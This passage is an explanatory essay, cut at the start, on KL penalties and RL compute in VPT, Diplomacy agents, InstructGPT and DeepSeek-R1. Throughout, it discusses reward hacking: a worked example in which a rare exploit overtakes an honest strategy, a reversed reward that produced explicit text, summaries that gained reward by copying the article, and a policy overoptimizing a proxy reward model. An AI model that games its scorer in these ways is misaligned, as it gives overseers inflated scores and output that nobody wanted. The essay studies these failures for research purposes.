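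Human data also did not make self-play safe from the kind of blind spot found in KataGo. Nine of the twelve agents in AlphaStar's training were "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the other agents. Adding exploiters raised the score from 6 to 62 per cent on a measure of how well a whole group of agents holds up against counter-strategies.

### VPT

Online videos of Minecraft show what players did, but not which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. They then labelled 70,000 hours of online video with this model and trained a second network on it to predict the next action from past frames alone. Like a base model, the second network continues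 play in a roughly human way without pursuing a particular goal. It could chop down trees and made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

The RL task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Proficient players usually need more than twenty. The agent earned reward for each item on the way, up to a limit for every item except diamonds and diamond pickaxes. It was rewarded for at most eight logs, for example, so it could not keep collecting points from wood as the CoastRunners boat did from its targets.

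RL training often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. Random key presses are nearly useless in Minecraft, where collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty on the agent's KL divergence from the frozen imitation policy. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, this penalty makes it act like a person. A large penalty stopped the agent from learning the task and a small one failed to protect its existing skills, so the researchers started with a weight of 0.2 and reduced it slightly after every iteration.

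| Starting policy | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None (entropy bonus) | Almost no reward; sometimes broke leaves to get sticks |
| Trained on all the videos | Yes | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on videos of the early game | No | Stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million attempts, at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

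People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of attempts, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made the diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent.

Baker and colleagues attribute the failure without the penalty to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. While learning to chop trees for reward, the agent probably lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe before it had a chance to use it. The evidence is one run with the penalty and one without. The run without the penalty used a lower learning rate because at the usual rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers chose the best of five rates for this run, so the comparison favoured the unpenalised agent.

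The agent stopped progressing early in RL. The main imitation network trained on about 150 billion frames, from thirty passes through its 70,000 hours of video, while 100,000 attempts at the task take 1.2 billion. The RL experiments used a smaller network, but if its imitation training was similar, the agent had stalled by the time RL had used less than 1 per cent as many frames as imitation, so a low ratio of RL to imitation did not prevent the stall.

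### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalty's effect can be calculated exactly for a single choice among behaviours. Let p(y) be the prior probability of behaviour y, r(y) its reward, π(y) its probability under the new policy and β the weight of the penalty. RL then looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y)).

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the prior. Increasing π(y) slightly raises the first term at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate β ln(π(y)/p(y)) + β. Because the probabilities must sum to one, any increase for one behaviour has to come from another. At the best policy no such transfer can help, so the net gain must equal the same constant, λ, for every behaviour:

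r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)) − β = λ.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all behaviours, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy is the prior with each behaviour multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a second proof, which covers whole sequences of actions. It rewrites the quantity being maximised as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the formula's policy. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy can do better.

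*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the result as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for rewards based on human preferences and for verifiable rewards, since only the source of r(y) differs.

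Suppose a model follows an honest strategy in 1 per cent of attempts, with an average reward of 0.6. Once in a million attempts it uses an exploit that earns a reward of 1. All other attempts earn nothing. At β = 0.1, the honest strategy's weight is 0.01 × e⁶, or about 4.03, and the exploit's is 0.000001 × e¹⁰, or about 0.022. The other attempts have a combined weight of about 0.99. Dividing each weight by the total of all three gives the first row of the table.

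| β | Honest strategy | Exploit | Everything else | Average reward | KL divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.9% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 0.05% | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.002% | 99.998% | practically 0 | 1.00 | 13.8 |

Changing β by a factor of five turns the exploit from a rare behaviour into almost all of what the model does, and the average reward rises throughout.

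The exploit overtakes the honest strategy when β falls below the gap between their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their priors, which here is 0.4 / ln(10,000), or about 0.043. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer would lower this threshold only to 0.025. Improving the scorer to narrow the reward gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would lower it to 0.011.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. The derivation averages over the new policy's behaviour, which penalises the agent for doing things the prior would rarely do, whereas VPT's penalty averages over the prior's actions, which penalises the agent for abandoning things a person would do. With VPT's penalty, the best policy for a single choice is ρ p(y)/(λ − r(y)), where ρ is the weight of the penalty and λ is again a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

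With the rewards in the example and a weight of 0.2, this reversed penalty would give the exploit about 80 per cent of the probability, compared with about 0.01 per cent under the penalty in the derivation. VPT's version suited its purpose of preserving skills, but it would be a poor defence against a rare exploit.

### Diplomacy and private conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, sometimes an ally's, and the support order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they rely on shared habits about who helps whom and how. A player's score depends on the number of centres held, and seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

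In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without using any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, uses a policy learned from human games and looks one move ahead.

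| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that each training run had settled into its own stable set of conventions, in which outsiders do badly. DORA did not do well at both tables, as it should have if it were simply stronger than SearchBot. Agents from the two runs also did not fit in with each other, which suggests that the runs had not found the same best strategy.

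The agent that started from human play did much better among human-like opponents, partly because it always drew its candidate moves from the original imitation policy during training and the researchers stopped training early. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called DNVI that also started from imitation, but RL could change the policy that proposed its moves. In about 630 games kept out of training, the most probable moves of both DNVI and DORA matched the human players' moves less often as training went on, so starting from imitation had not been enough for DNVI to keep human conventions.

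The 2022 paper's solution was to subtract λ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy from each player's expected score. The search for a move runs in rounds, and in each one the probability of an action is proportional to

exp((Q + λ ln τ) / (κ + λ)),

where Q is the action's average expected score so far, τ is its probability under the imitation policy and κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds continue. When κ approaches zero, this becomes τ exp(Q/λ), the formula derived above with λ in place of β.

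The resulting Diplodocus agents modelled players as varying in how closely they follow human habits. During self-play each player drew its λ at random, from 0.0001 or 0.1 in one version and from 0.01 or 0.1 in the other. To choose its own moves in real games, Diplodocus used 0.0001 after the first turn. At that value, an improvement of just 0.001 in expected score multiplies an action's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to its human probability, so the penalty hardly restrained the final choice. The agent stayed compatible with people because it had trained among human-like players, modelled its opponents as human-like, and considered only moves that its policy network rated likely.

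The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. An agent that had learned only to beat imitations of human players averaged 23 per cent and ranked sixth. The margins of error were several points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA was much clearer. It also appeared in games among agents alone, where Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and DORA 13.

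### A longer run without the penalty

The earlier toy update multiplies each behaviour's probability by 1.5 raised to the power of its reward, with no penalty. After n updates, the probability of behaviour y is proportional to p(y) × 1.5ⁿʳ⁽ʸ⁾, which is the penalty formula with β = 1/(n ln 1.5), or about 2.5/n. About 25 updates therefore produce the same policy as a penalty with β = 0.1, about 49 match β = 0.05, and about 123 match β = 0.02. In this toy update, running longer has the same effect as lowering β, so stopping early acts like a penalty.

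Some practical evidence supports the comparison. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same distance from the starting policy, the penalty yields more measured reward but no more of what the developer wanted.

The most important limit of the comparison is that training with a fixed penalty converges. At β = 0.1 the exploit's share settles at 0.4 per cent, and ten times as much compute would leave it there. Without the penalty, each update increases the exploit's share until the policy does nothing else. The compute ratio should therefore matter much more for unpenalised runs. VPT falls between the two because its penalty shrinks during training.

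Both formulas also assume that training takes account of every behaviour, however rare. Real RL cannot reinforce an exploit that no rollout has tried, so short runs may look safer than the formula predicts. The example also fixes the honest strategy's reward at 0.6, but that strategy may improve with practice, which would narrow the exploit's advantage.

In the formula, two behaviours with the same reward keep their relative probabilities however long training lasts. This doesn't always hold for a neural network, because it uses the same parameters for many behaviours and training one can damage another, as VPT's forgotten skills suggest. In Diplomacy, the rewards also changed during self-play, because the value of a convention depended on what the other players did, and those players were changing too.

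### Language models with a weak penalty or none

RLHF for models such as InstructGPT normally includes a penalty for diverging from the model as it was before RL, while DeepSeek's penalty limits only the size of each step. Results from the game agents suggest what may happen when a model is trained with only the second kind of penalty.

VPT suggests that a model could lose pretrained skills that RL is not rewarding, possibly even when RL compute is small relative to pretraining. The risk should be greatest on long tasks, where a model must retain the skills for later steps while it is still learning the early ones. A language model that can already solve some of its training problems is better placed than VPT, because RL can reinforce complete solutions from the start.

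The Diplomacy results suggest that a model may keep its score while giving up human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues take language as their clearest example, since an agent that learned to communicate through self-play alone would almost certainly not end up speaking English. A language model begins with English, but DNVI also began with human conventions, those of Diplomacy, and still drifted away from them. The parallel is closest when a model writes for itself, as in a chain of thought, or for copies of itself, because writer and reader then change together. It is weaker when the model writes for people or ordinary software, which do not adapt to its habits.

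The game agents give less direct evidence about exploits because their rewards were fairly sound. Winning was the goal in StarCraft and Diplomacy, and VPT's limits on rewarded items removed the most obvious loophole. The prediction for language models with imperfect scorers therefore rests mainly on the formula, though AlphaStar's restraint modestly supports the value of a human prior.

Developers may also have less reason to use a penalty in language models. The penalty made AlphaStar and VPT stronger because they would otherwise have failed to find or keep useful strategies. A model that already solves many of its tasks needs less of that help, and a strong penalty can limit its score.

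Even a strong penalty offers little protection from shortcuts that people often take, because those are already common in human text. If the exploit in the worked example had a prior probability of one in a thousand, its probability after training at β = 0.1 would be 81 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent under the original prior.

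## InstructGPT: a ratio under two per cent

GPT-3 was a base model and often ignored users' requests. OpenAI trained it to follow written instructions and called the result InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The raters even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

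### Three training steps

The procedure followed *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts to imitate answers that about 40 contractors had written.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0.2, for example, means a predicted 55 per cent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 1 means 73 per cent.

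Third, OpenAI used PPO to raise the reward. The model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, and each episode ended after one answer. Training maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(t),

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer, r the reward, π the current policy and π₀ the fine-tuned model from which RL started. The β term is the KL penalty analysed in the section on AlphaStar, VPT and Diplomacy, with β = 0.02. In the last term, t is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI first trained with γ = 0 and added the last term to repair some damage that RL had done. It calls the repaired version PPO-ptx, and this is the version it means by InstructGPT.

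### Where the 60 petaflop/s-days went

Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, the RL stage 60 and GPT-3's pretraining 3,640. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is therefore about 1.6 per cent.

Even that probably overstates the amount of RL. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for PPO-ptx, which used eight passages of pretraining text for every RL answer, or about 2 million in all. If each passage filled the model's 2,000-token context, the standard formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 4.1 billion tokens, or about 50 petaflop/s-days. The RL answers and their prompts could add at most about 8. The sum is close to 60, which suggests that the RL itself used around 0.2 per cent of the pretraining compute and that most of the stage's compute went to further training on pretraining text.

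RL also made few updates. OpenAI split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and updated the model on each part, for a total of about 4,000 updates, compared with about 7 million for OpenAI Five.

### Lost skills

This small amount of RL damaged skills GPT-3 already had. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

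| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RL | RL with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused some of the losses, but RL accounts for most of the drop on the first three tests. This comparison is approximate because the supervised model in the table had more fine-tuning than the one RL started from. Mixing pretraining text into RL training (PPO-ptx) recovered most of what RL had lost. PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on translation, and on SQuADv2 and DROP when the prompt contained no solved examples.

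A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers the model writes during RL, so it does not directly protect skills that the RL prompts never require. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills.

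PPO-ptx did not stop the drift either. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 answers instead of 256,000, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Mixing in pretraining text also brought back habits that RL was meant to remove. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model gave true and informative answers 52 per cent of the time after plain RL and 29 per cent after PPO-ptx, using the same prompt format.

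### A reversed reward

An accident at OpenAI three years earlier shows which parts of the pretrained prior a KL penalty protects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. The reward was the score from a model of human choices, minus a KL penalty.

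A code refactor introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because it turns the penalty for text the base model would hardly ever write into a bonus. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled. The penalty kept working, and only the preference for happy text was inverted. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

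So the penalty kept the text fluent while the reward determined its subject. If a policy writes only one kind of text, but writes it exactly as the base model would, its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the base model writes that kind of text. In their normal runs on this task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to allow a divergence of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). A subject that the base model chose once in 22,000 passages could therefore fill all of the output at that divergence. Broken grammar raises the divergence much more, since every odd word adds to it.

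Without any penalty, the model also lost fluency. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, it continued a romantic sentence with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Ziegler and colleagues also found reward overfitting without a bug. They trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time for news and 96 per cent for Reddit. The news model had learned to copy, with 98 per cent of its sentences taken straight from the article. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

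RL had amplified the model's existing tendency to copy. The share of its news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10 per cent before RL to 78 per cent afterwards. When RL began instead from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries, only 30 per cent of sentences were copies. Raters still preferred the copying model, and its summaries were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found 29 accurate ones from the copying model and 20 from the other.

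### Reward-model overoptimization

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy can raise its score without producing answers people like better. Measuring this directly would take a great many human ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

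The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They used PPO with no KL penalty, and also best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of the policy's n answers has the highest proxy score.

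One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34.

Individual prompts are noisy, but the averages follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let every score start at zero. The gold scores fit

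best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are now constants of the fit, and β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The RL formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then checked it with n up to 60,000, and it still held.

The RL curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero, which happens at ln d = α/β − 1. The gold score there is β times d. The score falls back to zero at ln d = α/β, where the policy's KL is e², or about 7.4, times its KL at the peak. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 in both columns.

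| KL from the initial policy | Gold score, β = 0.5 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 55 | 0.0 | 1.47 |
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.8 |

In the experiments, β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's size, while α hardly changed for RL. A larger reward model therefore raises the gold score's peak and moves it further out, as in the second column. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked.

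Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy, which can slow the rise in the true score but cannot make it fall. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, only half of any gain in proxy score is real. They attribute falls in the true score to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will still reward length after extra words have stopped helping. They had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones.

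"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger pretrained model was therefore no better protected against overoptimization at a given distance from its starting point. It did move a little less per step, so pretraining may slow the drift without making it safer. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers only two model sizes.

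The second result supports the earlier comparison between a KL penalty and stopping early. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score did not change. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each step also slows the policy's drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

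Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT models poorly when the penalty coefficient β was 0 and best when it was 0.01 or 0.02. The findings are compatible if the unpenalised runs went past their peak, since every run trained on the same number of answers. In that case, a shorter unpenalised run might have done as well as the penalised ones.

Because the gold model is correct by definition, the synthetic set-up cannot reproduce a case like the copied summaries, where the human ratings did not reflect what the researchers wanted.

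### Later findings

The RL curve also describes training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested algorithms such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The RL curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

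A better remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. Gao and colleagues had calculated that covering the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd ln k. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same at every stage and must fail when the stages become very short. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method that corrects and retrains the reward model as the policy changes. Tuning the KL penalty improved ordinary PPO, but PPO still did not match the version with the retrained reward model, either in best gold score or in gold score at a given KL.

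*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) asks how much drift a given amount of human data can support. It uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

More divergence helps until K reaches the order of log M, after which the number of comparisons is the limit. Using twice as much divergence would therefore require squaring the number of comparisons, from 100,000 to 10 billion. The law fitted the experiments closely, but they used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities, so it may not hold exactly for long RL runs. If it does, human comparisons are a poor basis for RL that uses a lot of compute, which may help explain why later developers used most of their RL compute on tasks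 with verifiable rewards.

The KL penalty remains standard when the reward is a learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical of RLHF and, like the early papers, explains that the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

### How much the small ratio helped

InstructGPT's KL penalty was too weak to explain why the model stayed so close to GPT-3. At β = 0.02, the formula derived earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000 if its reward is just 0.2 higher. The reward model predicts that people would choose that answer only 55 per cent of the time. If training had reached this optimum, the model would have written almost nothing except the answers the reward model scored highest. The short run of about 4,000 updates and the pretraining text mixed into it probably did most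 to keep the model close to GPT-3.

The small budget also made rare exploits hard to find. With 256,000 answers, a behaviour that the starting model showed once in a million attempts had about a 23 per cent chance of appearing at all. But the small budget gave little protection from faults already common in human text or in the model's first attempts. For example, InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned this from raters, whose instructions favoured admitting uncertainty. Long answers and copied sentences are also faults that a model can easily find.

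InstructGPT had far less to exploit than the boat-racing agent. It wrote one answer and received one score, with no files to edit, tests to rewrite or game to keep playing. It would therefore be wrong to credit the low ratio with the absence of the stranger exploits seen in game agents.

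## DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2: ratios that can be estimated

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two models, R1-Zero and R1, whose reward came mainly from checking their answers, whereas InstructGPT's came from a model of human preferences. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, while R1 first learned to imitate examples of clear reasoning. DeepSeek has published enough about their training for outsiders to estimate the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute.

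### RL straight from the base model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The prompt, described in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), told the model to reason between two markers and then give its answer. A correct answer earned one reward, and correct use of the markers earned another of equal weight. A program compared mathematics answers with the known ones and ran code on hidden tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these questions because it had seen policies exploit them in large RL runs.

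Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from the base model's 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, attribute the base model's score to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining text. They also found that some web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so what the base model learned in pretraining did not come only from people.

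The model's answers grew much longer during RL. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, so the higher limit may have contributed to the surge along with further training.

R1-Zero's KL penalty measured distance from a reference copy of the policy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, or about 26 times over the 10,400 steps of training, so the penalty did not tie the policy to the base model. Guo and colleagues wanted the policy to be free to explore over thousands of steps. They also point out that PPO usually subtracts its penalty from the reward at every token, which can discourage long answers. DeepSeek's method makes the penalty a separate term in the training objective.

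### From 18 per cent to 5 per cent or less

Epoch AI put R1-Zero's RL at about 20 per cent of the pretraining compute, which is 18 per cent before rounding.

DeepSeek's own figures are much lower. Guo and colleagues report 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The total of 147,000 hours costs $294,000 at $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 hours for pretraining and a cost of $5.576 million for the whole V3 run. The R1 project therefore came to a little over 5 per cent of V3 in both hours and money. The R1 total leaves out preliminary experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and different chips.

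Most of the gap comes from the number of answers per training step. DeepSeek had not disclosed this number when Epoch AI made its estimate, so Epoch AI borrowed 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each from DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek later disclosed 32 questions with 16 attempts each. Using the average answer length of 4,000 tokens that Epoch AI read from one of DeepSeek's graphs, the two calculations are

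Epoch AI: 8,000 steps × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

DeepSeek's settings: 10,400 steps × 32 × 16 × 4,000 ≈ 21 billion tokens.

Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated only about 211 billion tokens.

| Calculation | RL | Pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Epoch AI's estimate | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 18% |
| R1-Zero, DeepSeek's settings, 4,000 tokens per answer | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2% |
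| R1-Zero, DeepSeek's settings, longest possible answers | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9% |
| R1-Zero, chip-hours | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero, fine-tuning data and R1, chip-hours | 147,000 | 2,664,000 | 5.5% |

The reported hours also rule out the 18 per cent figure. Epoch AI puts an H800's top speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips running constantly at that speed would perform only about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours, less than Epoch AI's estimate.

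DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through its questions, which doesn't match its other figures, because 10,400 steps of 32 questions make about four passes through a set of 80,000. The discrepancy is far too small to justify the higher estimate.

On these figures, RL used its chips at most half as efficiently as pretraining did, and perhaps only a twentieth as efficiently. A likely reason is that chips had to wait for the longest answers. In each round, R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers, and DeepSeek then updated it 16 times on that batch. The 198-hour run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes to write. Chips that finished shorter answers early would stand idle until the longest one was done.

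The final R1 model received even less RL directly. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's outputs to help create examples, and trained an intermediate model on them. It then started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the intermediate model, and finished with 1,700 steps of RL. Those steps used at most 0.3 per cent of the pretraining compute. The 5 per cent figure therefore includes RL on earlier models that supplied training examples for R1 but not its starting parameters.

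By the lower figures, R1-Zero's whole RL run used no more compute than OpenAI Five's learning step, which took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate implied that R1-Zero's run used nine times as much. With 5.3 million rollouts instead of half a billion, R1-Zero had about a 0.5 per cent chance of ever trying an exploit that the base model would attempt once in a billion tries. It would almost certainly have tried one that the base model would attempt once in a million.

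### Low ratios in Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is one of two models in Epoch AI's analysis with ratios under 1 per cent, but it used more chip time for RL than the disclosed figure for R1-Zero. Its ratio is low because pretraining its parent, Llama 3.1 405B, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with 64 questions per step and 8 attempts at each, giving 512 answers per step, the same as R1-Zero, but ran only 90 steps. Phi-4-reasoning therefore had very little RL, whereas Llama-Nemotron Ultra had a good deal of RL on top of a base that took an unusual amount of compute to pretrain. If the effect of RL on a model depends on its absolute amount, Llama-Nemotron Ultra belongs with R1-Zero, despite its low ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

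### Mixed languages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues suspect the mixing happened because V3-Base's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages.

That does not explain why RL would make language mixing more common, since a reward that ignored language should have left the proportions unchanged. Guo and colleagues tested the trend on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Over about 5,000 steps of RL, its reasoning became steadily less consistent in language. When they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, consistency stayed stable. This reward left the model's mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

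The small loss in coding may mean that mixing languages helped a little, although any extra reward can distract from the main one. Mixing may also have spread by accident. When a correct English solution happens to contain a stray Chinese word, RL reinforces the word along with the rest. Later work at DeepSeek fits this explanation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the company preserved language consistency by excluding the least likely tokens while the model wrote and applying the same exclusion during learning.

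DeepSeek took several steps to make R1 readable. It collected R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept only those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used those examples to rewrite the rest, with instructions that included translating the reasoning into the language of the question. People checked the results, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on them before its first RL stage, which included the language reward. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning with mixed languages or long paragraphs when it created the 800,000 examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

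The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, according to a press release from Nature Asia. R1 was therefore made readable without losing its mathematical ability, but it also had extra training, so only the experiment on the small model isolates the effect of readability. R1 still mixes languages occasionally.

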